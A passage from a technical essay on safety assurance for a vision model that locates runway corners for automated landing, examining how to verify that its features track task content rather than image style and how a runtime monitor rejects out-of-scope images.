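They train an encoder *g* so that part of its output is the same for both images. They prove that this part contains all the information about content and nothing else, under four main conditions:

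- The process *f* that turns factors into images is smooth and reversible, so no two scenes give the same image.
- Every combination of factors can occur.
- Every stylistic factor changes in some pairs.
- The encoder keeps as much information as possible, since otherwise it could satisfy the training goal by giving the same output for every image.

The proof is by contradiction. If the shared part depended on some stylistic factor, it would differ within the pairs where that factor changes, but training has made it the same within every pair. The third condition fails if the sky is clear in every image, because the sky then never changes.

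The theorem identifies content only as a block, so an encoder could satisfy it even if every number in its output mixed runway width with runway angle. The theorem therefore gives more support to the claim that part of the embedding carries content than to labels for individual atoms.

The size of the shared block also matters. In experiments, when von Kügelgen and colleagues made it too small, it held a mixture of only some of the content, and when they made it too large, the spare capacity held style. Fixing the contentful half of a dictionary at 256 atoms is a similar guess, with no evidence that 256 is the right size.

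Content can also predict style without containing it. In one of the simulations, style depended partly on content, and the learned content explained 99% of the variation in true content and 80% of the variation in style. In a simulation where content and style were unrelated, it explained 7% of the variation in style. Likewise, if Bing Maps images happened to show more wide runways, an engineer could partly predict an image's source from runway width, but this would not show that the width feature contains anything about Bing Maps.

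### Matching distributions without pairs

Comparing activation rates uses the overall distribution in each source rather than pairs. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting unpaired or unaligned domains. It proves that content is identifiable if its distribution is the same in every domain and the styles vary enough. The styles vary enough if every set of scenes that content alone does not define differs in probability between at least two domains.

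This condition corresponds closely to the runway test. An atom's activation rate in a source is the probability that it is active on a patch from that source. If the content distributions match across sources, an atom that depends only on content has the same rate in all of them. If the styles vary enough, an atom that depends on style must have different rates in at least two sources. Sources with different mixes of airports violate the content requirement, and sources in which shadows are equally common violate the style requirement.

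The theorem still does not guarantee the runway labels. It applies to a model trained to reproduce the images in every domain, with unlimited data, and it compares whole distributions instead of one atom at a time. For example, two atoms could each be active on 10% of patches in every source, but always together in X-Plane and never together in Bing Maps. Each atom would have a coefficient of zero, but the combination would reveal the source.

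Identifying style requires a further assumption. Timilsina and colleagues assume that a small change in content and a small change in style alter the image in perpendicular directions. If this is only approximately true, their method still identifies content, but the learned style contains some information about content. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a linear model, where the invariant factors can be identified in a form common to all environments, but the other factors only in a separate form for each environment.

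### How many sources are enough?

The number of sources required depends on the assumptions. In this table, *d* is the number of independent ways in which style can vary:

| Result | Main assumptions | Environments needed | Largest *d* with four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work by Xie, Kong and their colleagues | All factors are independent of each other within a domain | 2*d* + 1 | 1 |
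| *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) | Factors are independent once the environment and label are known, and the environments differ in *d* independent ways | *d* + 1 | 3 |
| Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* | Linear data and a linear representation | More than *d* | 3 |
| Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* | Content as a whole is independent of style, and styles vary enough | As few as 2 | No fixed limit |

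Style can vary in at least six ways (colour, contrast, sharpness, texture, shadow and haze), so four sources are too few under the first three results. Shrestha and Fu's result is more encouraging, and they also show that the sizes of the content and style parts need not be known in advance if training favours a sparse style. But they too require the sources to differ enough, and more sources do not help if they all have clear skies.

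Rosenfeld and colleagues studied invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features from which the same final predictor is best in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method, gave a guarantee that requires the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters in the representation. It also reported that two environments were often enough in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found a simple family of problems in which two environments contain enough information, yet a practical version of the method still fails. The method therefore needs to be checked even when the environments contain enough information.

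For nonlinear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can behave almost exactly like the ideal invariant one in the training environments, and nearly meet the method's training goal, but still rely on the unstable features for almost every input in an environment that is different enough. If the relationship between those features and the label reverses there, the predictor's accuracy falls almost to zero. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a predictor. Even so, an assurance case should limit its claim about contentful atoms to the range of appearance that the developers tested, and should treat real camera images as a new environment until the developers have data from a real camera.

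### Paired images

LARDv2 allows a better test because its sources render the same scenarios. Developers can compare an atom's activity patch by patch in two renderings of the same scene. A useful measure is the overlap, which is the number of positions where the atom is active in both images divided by the number where it is active in at least one.

Suppose atoms C and D are both active on 10% of patches in X-Plane and 10% in Bing Maps. Atom C responds to threshold markings in both sources, so its overlap is close to 100%. Atom D responds to white stripes in X-Plane and pale roofs in Bing Maps, so its overlap is close to zero. If its activity in the two sources were unrelated, the overlap would be about 5%. The coefficient of variation is zero for both atoms, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

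Valentin and colleagues cropped each image at random, so the developers would have to apply the same crop to both images in a pair before comparing them. The sources can also place the same runway a few metres apart. With the camera described earlier, a three-metre offset moves the runway by about 0.9 pixels at a distance of 3 km, but by 9.5 pixels at 280 m, which is more than half a patch. At short range, the developers should therefore also count activity in a neighbouring patch as a match.

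Pairs remove the effect of different airport mixes, but they cannot expose style that never changes within a pair. *SplitJEPA* (2026) makes this requirement precise for a method that learns separate invariant and variable parts from matched examples. If Δ*z* is the difference between the variable parts of two matched examples, then every nonzero direction *v* must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v^{\top} \Delta z)^2\right] > 0$$

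Every aspect of style must differ within at least some pairs. Pairs from four clear-weather sources do not vary in cloud, but a flight simulator could render the same approach with and without it. Changing one condition at a time would also show which aspect of style an atom responds to. Haze must be varied carefully because it can hide part of the runway, which changes the visible content as well as the style.

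Rendering the scene again is better than applying a filter to the finished picture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of images of three-dimensional objects. When they changed the colours in the scene itself, a classifier identified the object from the learned content with a score of 1.00. When they distorted the colours of the finished images instead, the score was 0.42. They observe that filters can introduce variation that no real scene has and can change several factors at once.

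### Writing down the required features first

These comparisons all define content indirectly, as whatever stays the same when the source changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that the choice of how to alter the images implicitly determines what counts as content, and that this is particularly important in safety-critical uses. Mucsányi and colleagues write that tasks are "always defined by humans" and are not inherent in the data. Someone therefore has to specify what belongs to the task of finding runway corners.

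Valentin and colleagues list a formal specification of which atoms should be contentful as future work. There is a precedent in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, which concerns vision-based landing and uses the earlier version of the same dataset. ODD stands for operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is specified to work. The paper translates constraints on the whole system into properties of images, so that engineers can check whether a dataset meets them. A similar list for internal features might begin like this:

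| Feature | Connection to the task | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right runway edges | Every corner lies on one of them | Calculated from the known corners |
| Near and far ends | Each contains two corners | Calculated from the known corners |
| Threshold markings | Distinguish a runway from a taxiway | People label a sample |
| Horizon | Disputable: may help to tell the far end from the near end, but no corner lies on it | Calculated from the camera's orientation |
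| Taxiway edges | Should not determine the corners, but may help to rule out the wrong strip | People label a sample |

The developers should write the list before they see the atoms, or they may justify whatever they find. If the list comes first, the separation claim could fail, because a required feature might have no matching atom. The developers would also have to decide how to classify disputable cases. Valentin and colleagues count horizon lines as contentful, for example, but a model can locate a runway's corners without seeing the horizon.

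Developers can use labelled patches to check each match. Suppose the left edge crosses six of the 256 patches in an image, and an atom is active on five of these and on 15 others. The atom is active on 83% of the edge patches, but only 25% of the patches it is active on contain the edge, so "left edge" is the wrong name for it. The developers should calculate both figures for each image source. They should also erase the edge from some images and see whether the activity disappears.

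Labels have limits of their own. People can label only the concepts they think of, and the network may use a sound feature that nobody listed, such as the way a runway narrows towards the horizon. Related concepts also occur together, and an atom that seems to detect edges may really detect dark tarmac. The methods are therefore more useful in combination:

| Method | What it can expose | What it can miss |
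|---|---|---|
| Activation rates across sources | Atoms tied to one renderer | Shared style, and atoms like D |
| Pairs of the same scene | Atoms that respond to different things in different sources | Conditions that no pair varies |
| List written beforehand | Missing features, and stable atoms with no role in the task | Sound features that nobody listed |
| Labelled concepts | Atoms with misleading pictures | Concepts without labels |

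Where the methods disagree about an atom, the developers could mark it as unresolved and calculate the model's reliance on contentful features twice, counting the unresolved atoms first as contentful and then as stylistic. If the two results were close, the disputed labels would have little effect on the measured reliance. A large gap would mean that the unresolved atoms need more work.

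## How can it be shown that the output depends mostly on task features?

A contentful label shows what an atom responds to, but not whether the atom affects the corners. Valentin and colleagues estimate each atom's effect with a reliance score. Contentful atoms account for 82% (±5) of the total score across all atoms in the pretrained model and 80% (±4) in the model trained from scratch. The ± values show the variation across five seeds.

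### The reliance score

If the sparse description is accurate, a patch's score for corner *k*, which comes from the learned vector *w_k*, is a sum over atoms:

$$w_k^{\top} z_p \approx \sum_j (w_k^{\top} d_j)\, x_{jp}$$

Each term multiplies the atom's alignment with the corner's vector by the amount of the atom in the patch. To get one number per atom, Valentin and colleagues combine the four alignments into a single length and average the absolute amount over all patches of all images:

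$$\text{score}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert_2 \times \mathbb{E}\,|x_j|, \qquad \text{contentful share} = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ contentful}} \text{score}_j}{\sum_j \text{score}_j}$$

The rows of *W* are the four corner vectors. Suppose an atom's alignments with the four corners are 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0, which gives a length of 0.5. If the atom is active on 10% of patches with an average size of 4, its mean absolute amount is 0.4 and its score is 0.2.

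The paper's abstract describes the result as "almost all" of the output step's linear weight. That overstates 82%, since nearly a fifth of the weight is on stylistic atoms. The two models also have nearly the same share, although the one trained from scratch is much less accurate. That model may use the same kinds of features and compute them less precisely, so the similar shares do not refute the score. But the study includes no model that should get a low share, so it gives no evidence that such a model would get one.

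### Four problems with the score

The problems below follow from the formula, and Valentin and colleagues do not discuss them. The numbers are hypothetical.

The contentful share can be high even when the output step weights all atoms equally. If two contentful atoms each have a mean absolute amount of 0.4, two stylistic atoms each have 0.1, and all four are equally aligned with the output vectors, the contentful share is 0.8/1.0, or 80%.

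The labelling method could produce this imbalance by itself. Suppose there are 256 contentful atoms, each active on 4% of patches in every image source, and 256 stylistic atoms, each active on 4% of patches in one source and none in the other three. If the sources are the same size, each stylistic atom is active on 1% of all patches. If the atoms are otherwise alike, the contentful share is 4/(4 + 1), which is again 80%. Real atoms don't fit this pattern exactly, but the result is close enough to the published figures that the study needs a baseline, which it does not report.

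The developers could calculate a baseline by replacing the four output vectors with random vectors of the same length and repeating this many times. A random vector is equally aligned with every atom on average, so the baseline will be close to the contentful atoms' share of total activation. A baseline of 79% would mean that the trained output step has almost no preference for content, while 50% would mean that the preference is strong.

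The reliance score also takes no account of softmax, which, as noted earlier, depends only on the differences between scores. In the earlier soft-argmax example, three patches had scores of 0, 2 and 1. An atom that adds 5 to every patch changes them to 5, 7 and 6, and the softmax weights stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{s_p + 5}}{\sum_q e^{s_q + 5}} = \frac{e^5 e^{s_p}}{e^5 \sum_q e^{s_q}} = \frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}}$$

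The reliance score can understate the effect of an atom that is active on a single patch. Suppose the atom raises the score of a background patch centred on pixel 7 from −8 to 0. That patch now gets 8% of the weight, and the estimated corner moves from 121.2 to 111.7 pixels. Averaged over 256 patches, the atom's contribution is 8/256, or about 0.03. An atom that adds 0.5 to every patch's score would have a reliance score 16 times as high but would not move the estimated corner at all.

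Calculating the contentful share from absolute values hides contributions that cancel out. Suppose two contentful atoms are always active together, one adding 3 to a patch's score and the other subtracting 3, while a stylistic atom adds 1. The contentful share is 6/7, or 86%, but the two contentful atoms cancel, so the whole net change comes from the stylistic atom.

A signed measure in pixels would deal with both the constant shift and the cancellation. If α is a patch's softmax weight and *c* its centre, then a small change δ in the scores moves corner *k* by approximately

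$$\Delta \hat{u}_k \approx \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\,(c_p - \hat{u}_k)\,\delta_p$$

If δ is the same for every patch, the sum is zero. But the approximation is poor for large changes, so recalculating the corner is safer.

The remaining problem is that earlier parts of the network can let style affect how strongly a contentful atom is active. The model in the earlier example recognises one image source by its colours and shifts its answer one pixel to the left to match faulty labels. It could do this by slightly weakening a "runway edge" atom on the right-hand patch, which would lower that patch's score from 1 to 0.6 and move the corner from 121.2 to 120.1 pixels. The atom would still be active on the same patches in every source, so it would keep its contentful label, and the contentful share could be 100% even though the output depends on colour.

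### What happened with saliency maps

Saliency maps, an older kind of explanation, show why baselines matter. They highlight the pixels that are estimated to influence the output most, so a map that highlights the runway can be offered as evidence that the model relies on task features. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and comparing the maps before and after. If a map stays the same, it cannot reveal what the network learned.

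Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps do not depend on the learned weights. It also describes a second test, which compares the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, described earlier, raise the same concern about atoms.

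Even a map that depends on the weights may not expose a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to use shortcuts. One network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the team pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. Other networks learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background.

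The team checked whether a network used the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how often the answer changed to the class associated with the shortcut. They labeled a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut:

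| Explanation shown | People not told about possible shortcuts | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the only people who rejected the classifier were those who knew about the shortcuts and saw the concept scores. The maps also highlighted the hospital tag in normal networks that did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

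The team could judge the maps only because it knew which networks used a shortcut. The control experiment suggested earlier would test the reliance score in the same way, using a runway model trained on deliberately shifted labels.

### Removing atoms

Ablation measures an atom's effect directly. Engineers subtract the atom's contribution, *x_jp d_j*, from the embedding of every patch, rerun the output step and record how far each corner moves in pixels. They should subtract it from the original embedding, not the reconstruction, to keep the part the dictionary doesn't capture.

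This avoids the softmax problem and takes little compute. Removing each of 512 atoms in turn from 47,472 test images takes about 24 million runs of the small output step and no new runs of the transformer. Valentin and colleagues leave this to future work.

Removing atoms one at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose one patch scores 20 because two stylistic atoms each add 10, and the other 255 patches score 0. Removing either atom lowers the patch's weight only from nearly 100% to 98.9%, so neither seems to matter much. Removing both gives every patch the same weight and puts the predicted corner at the centre of the crop. Engineers should therefore also remove all the stylistic atoms together, and compare the result with that of removing an equally active random set of atoms.

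*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used a random control of this kind on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. The original model classified 68.8% of the images correctly, but only 22.4% in the worst combination of bird and background. Removing selected atoms from one layer raised this worst-group accuracy to 36.6%, while removing random atoms from the same layer left it at 22.4%. This is good evidence that the selected atoms contributed to the errors. But 36.6% was the best result across twelve layers and three dictionaries, and many of the other settings had little or no effect on accuracy.

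Removal can also create embeddings that no real image produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural embeddings with ones altered by three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. The altered embeddings differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other. In the runway model, zero is a normal value for any single atom, since only eight of the 512 are active in a patch, but an embedding with no active stylistic atoms may be much less normal.

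Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to see how far an ablation goes. They work with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. If a feature has the value *a* on one input and *a′* on its partner, they place any replacement value *v* on this scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

At λ = 1 the feature keeps its original value, at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is midway between the two. Suppose a haze atom has the value 6 in a hazy picture and 2 in a clear picture of the same scene. Removing the atom sets its value to 0, which gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2. This is twice as far from the midpoint as the clear picture's value, so the result could exaggerate the effect of clearer weather. Engineers should test several values between those that occur in real images.

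Ablation can also underestimate a feature's effect if other parts of the network compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer's effect increased. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such parts are already active before the damage, rather than switched on by it. In the four language models they studied, most of the compensating parts were already counteracting the feature's effect, and did so less once the feature was removed. Of the 81 downstream parts they could test, 68 changed their contribution reliably and roughly linearly as the feature moved between its natural values.

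In the runway model, only the output step comes after the embeddings, so no later layer can compensate for features ablated there. Later layers could compensate if engineers ablated features in earlier layers, which they would need to do to find out whether style influences a contentful atom.

### Swapping activations between images

Engineers can also replace a feature with its value from another image instead of removing it, a method called activation patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used it on a vision transformer trained to count objects. Copying the middle-layer activation of one object from a picture with two objects into a picture with one changed the model's answer from one to two. This showed that the activation affected the count, which reading the count from an activation would not have shown.

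The runway dataset suits this method because its sources render the same scenes. Engineers could take an X-Plane image and a Bing Maps image with the same crop, copy the amounts of all the stylistic atoms from one to the other, patch by patch, and measure how far the predicted corners move. If the reliance claim is true, they should barely move. Engineers could then take two images with the runway in different places and copy the contentful atoms from the second to the first, which should move the predicted corners most of the way to the runway's position in the second image.

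Swapping gives better evidence than removal because each copied value occurred in an image. But the combination of values may be unnatural, such as X-Plane edges on Bing Maps grass. Swapping in earlier layers can also produce the expected answer in the wrong way.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, demonstrated this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal behaviour, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen searched 1.4 million interventions for those that gave the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway.

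Two common checks measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. They scored only 0.21–0.46 on one of the two tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen's test restricts later neurons to the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82–1.00 when individual neurons left their usual range. When each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unusual, its score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models, and a refined version recovered only part of that drop.

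In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task when the search for interventions had to avoid the directions carrying the genuine signal. The problem therefore seems uncommon with ordinary swaps and more serious when an algorithm searches for an intervention that works. For the runway model, engineers should use simple swaps between matched images, starting with the final embeddings because no later layer could contain a hidden pathway.

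### Editing the image

The strongest evidence about reliance comes from changing one cue in the image and measuring how far the predicted corners move. This tests the whole network, so it can detect style that influences a contentful atom in an early layer. It also needs no dictionary or labels for atoms. Its weakness is that engineers have to choose which cues to change, but stylistic atoms are a good place to look for candidates.

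Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used edits to measure reliance on shape, texture and colour. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, with a 3 by 3 grid to disrupt overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

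| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, contrary to a well-known 2019 finding that they prefer texture. The earlier experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. This shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict, but not how much it depends on each in ordinary images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs or medical images, which is a reason to test a runway model's reliance on texture.

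Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the edits did not do equal damage. If shuffling destroys more useful information than smoothing, it will reduce accuracy more even in a network that relies equally on both cues. They measured damage by how well simple, hand-designed image features could still separate the categories:

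$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

*J* is the variation between categories divided by the variation within them. When the edits did similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

The disagreement is not fully settled, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits. They stretched and bent the images instead of shuffling pieces, and used a blur that weakens edges as well as texture. By one of their measures, blurring left only 57% of the original edge structure. Their objection to comparing unequal edits is still sound, and it applies to runways. A blur that hides grass texture also hides the thin edges of a runway seen from 5 km away, so a larger error after blurring would not show that the model relied on the grass.

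The runway task allows a cleaner test. If engineers render a scene with different colours and keep the geometry fixed, the correct corners stay where they were, so any movement in the predicted corners comes from the change in appearance. They should measure this movement as well as the error, because a predicted corner that goes from 1.5 pixels left of the true position to 1.5 pixels right of it has moved three pixels, but its error is the same size. In a simulator, they could also move the runway 50 m sideways and leave the surroundings in place, in which case the predicted corners should follow the runway.

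Erasing a cue is riskier than changing it, because the blank area may itself act as a cue. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. A network may classify a blacked-out top half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) avoids fill colours by removing the chosen patches from the transformer's input. The runway model could use this method for background patches, since soft-argmax can average over whichever patches remain.

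### Retraining only the output step

Kirichenko and colleagues also showed why the separation and reliance claims need separate evidence. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy in the worst group was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds well but gave the background too much weight.

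They then kept all the earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last one, on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. They did the same for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
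| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

A later method that edits only the last layer also worked on a vision transformer. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025), it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 89.3% to 93.6% and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

The runway model's output step is small, so engineers could easily retrain it on images with no link between appearance and corner position, then compare the old and new versions on unfamiliar styles. If the new version is much more accurate, the original output step probably relied on stylistic features that it did not need. If accuracy does not improve, the result is ambiguous, because the model may not have relied on style at all, or style may already have affected the contentful features in earlier layers.

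Retraining only the last layer also has limits as a remedy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts. Some biases also seem to lie in earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a network classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. Retraining the last layer on images without their normal textures raised this from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%.

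### How much is "mostly"?

An average share is weak evidence about any particular landing. Vandenburgh discusses a similar problem from the philosophy of law. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, this alone does not justify holding it liable for a particular crash, because nothing connects one of its buses to the crash. Likewise, a contentful share of 80% across all images does not show that task features determined the corners in a particular image.

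In the Waterbirds results, mean accuracy before retraining was 98.1%, although accuracy in the worst group was only 74.9%. The mean weighted each group by its share of the training data, and the two groups with mismatched backgrounds made up only 5% of that data. A mean can therefore hide poor accuracy in small groups, which is another reason to report results separately for each operating condition, as goal G3.3 requires.

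A proof would be stronger evidence than any average. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which a classifier sees only a few features of each input. One program, Merlin, selects features to help the classifier find the right class, and another, Morgana, selects features to mislead it. The classifier may also answer "don't know". It fails on an input if it does not give the right class from Merlin's features or if it gives a wrong class from Morgana's.

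Let ε be the best possible classifier's failure rate against the most effective Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's features completely determine the class on some set containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data. The guarantee may not hold for the rest. In one of their examples, ε is only 1/7, but each feature on its own is equally common in both classes. The theory covers choices between two classes, and their experiments used small datasets, so it does not yet apply to a network that returns coordinates.

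For the runway model, the earlier soft-argmax example showed that the threshold should be a limit in pixels, not a minimum share. That limit should depend on the error that the model already has. If a corner is off by *e* pixels and a change of style moves it by *s*, the new error is at most *e* + *s*, which happens when both point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the new error is √(*e*² + *s*²). To keep the total within two pixels:

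| Existing error (pixels) | Largest safe movement, same direction | Largest safe movement, right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

The pretrained model's median test error is 1.9 pixels, so on a typical image, style could move the corners only very slightly in the wrong direction before the error became too large. The half-pixel limit suggested earlier would be reasonable for a model with errors of up to 1.5 pixels, but this model would have to become more accurate first.

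Engineers could test such a limit by adapting Adebayo and colleagues' procedure. They would change the style of each image and count how often any corner moves by more than the limit. The cut-offs of 85% and 10% were suitable for sorting experimental networks, but a landing system needs a much lower one. By the rule of three, 300 independent scenes without a violation would show with 95% confidence that violations occur in at most 1% of scenes, but only for the kinds of style change tested. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 such scenes. LARDv2 may be too small for that, because its many images cover only 260 airports and images of the same runway are not independent.

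## Can the same features be checked while the system is running?

Averages over thousands of test images may convince a reviewer that the runway model relies mostly on task features, but in flight the model may receive an image unlike any of those tested. If snow covered the threshold markings, for example, the model would still return four corners, because soft-argmax always outputs a position for each corner.

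Valentin and colleagues propose a monitor that runs alongside the model and checks whether the embeddings contain the expected task features. If they do not, the system discards the estimate. In Burton's classification of evidence, this is a measure that catches errors during operation.

### Out-of-model-scope images

Valentin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope if the model's internals lack the contentful features that its output relies on. This differs from two more familiar reasons to reject an image:

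| Problem | Example | How a monitor could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the operational design domain | A night approach, when the specification covers only daylight | Check the time, position and weather |
| Statistically odd output | Five separately trained models put the far corners in five different places | Compare the outputs |
| Out-of-model-scope input | A daylight approach to a runway with an unusual surface, where the corners look plausible but no runway atoms are active | Check the atoms |

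Before the runway study, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defined a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct. If the model finds the edges of the wrong parallel runway, the image is out of scope under this definition but in scope under the runway study's. Safety depends on whether the output is correct, but no monitor can check that directly in flight because the right answer is unknown.

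Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain why checking operating conditions is not enough. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign because few training images show it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of poor training settings. A sensor that checks the car's location and the weather would not detect either failure to learn.

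### How the monitor works

The monitor first summarises the image in one vector. It averages the patch embeddings using the same softmax weights α that the output step uses to locate the corners, then averages the results for the four corners:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_{p} \alpha_{pk}\, z_p$$

Patches that strongly influenced the corners therefore dominate the summary. The patch with the coloured square is left out. Matching pursuit then decomposes *s* into at most eight atoms, and the monitor records only whether each atom is active (*a_j* = 1) or not (*a_j* = 0). A logistic classifier turns this record into a probability that the image is in scope:

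$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad t = b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j, \qquad b \le 0, \quad \beta_j \ge 0$$

Training also penalises the sum of the weights β, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so a reviewer has only a few atoms to inspect.

For example, suppose *b* is −2 and three atoms have nonzero weights: threshold markings (1.5), runway edge (1.2) and horizon (0.8). The probability is 12% when none of them are active, 67% when threshold markings and runway edge are active, and 82% when all three are active.

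Because *b* cannot be positive, an image with none of the listed atoms gets a probability of at most 50%, so it is rejected if acceptance requires more than that. No weight can be negative, so an active atom never lowers the probability. Without these constraints, the classifier could learn to accept every image that lacks a "forest" atom, including images with no runway.

The constraints also prevent any atom from serving as a warning. For example, if the dictionary had an atom for the large painted cross that marks a closed runway, the monitor could not use it to reduce trust.

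### Crops with and without a runway

Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor on two sets of crops from the test images. In one set, every crop contained the whole runway. In the other, all four runway corners lay outside the crop, so the model could not give the right answer. They fitted the classifier to 70% of the crops and evaluated it on the rest.

At one setting of the penalty, the classifier used 34 (±6) of the 512 atoms and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 (±0.01). Of the selected atoms, 78% (±8) were contentful, compared with 50% for a random selection.

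The 50% baseline may be too low. The penalty favours atoms that are active in many images, since a rare atom does little to separate the two sets. Rare atoms are also more likely to get a stylistic label by chance, as explained earlier. A random selection of equally common atoms would be a fairer baseline. Whichever baseline is used, about seven of the 34 atoms are stylistic, so the appearance of a particular simulator can add trust, which does not fit the definition of out-of-model-scope. The developers could allow only contentful atoms and measure how much performance falls.

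The ROC curve plots the share of bad images that a monitor rejects against the share of good images that it rejects, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random crop with a runway gets a higher trust score than a random crop without one. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that every crop with a runway scores higher than every crop without one.

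An area of 0.96 doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Consider two monitors:

- The first gives 4% of the runway-free crops a higher score than any runway crop, and ranks everything else correctly. It can reject 96% of the bad crops with no false alarms.
- The second gives 4% of the runway crops a lower score than any runway-free crop, and ranks everything else correctly. It cannot reject a single bad crop without first rejecting 4% of the good ones. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm every 2.5 seconds.

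Both have an area of 0.96. If the scores in each set instead followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1% false alarms would miss 44% of the bad crops. If one image in 10,000 were bad, only about one alarm in 180 would be genuine. The developers would need to choose a threshold and report both of its error rates.

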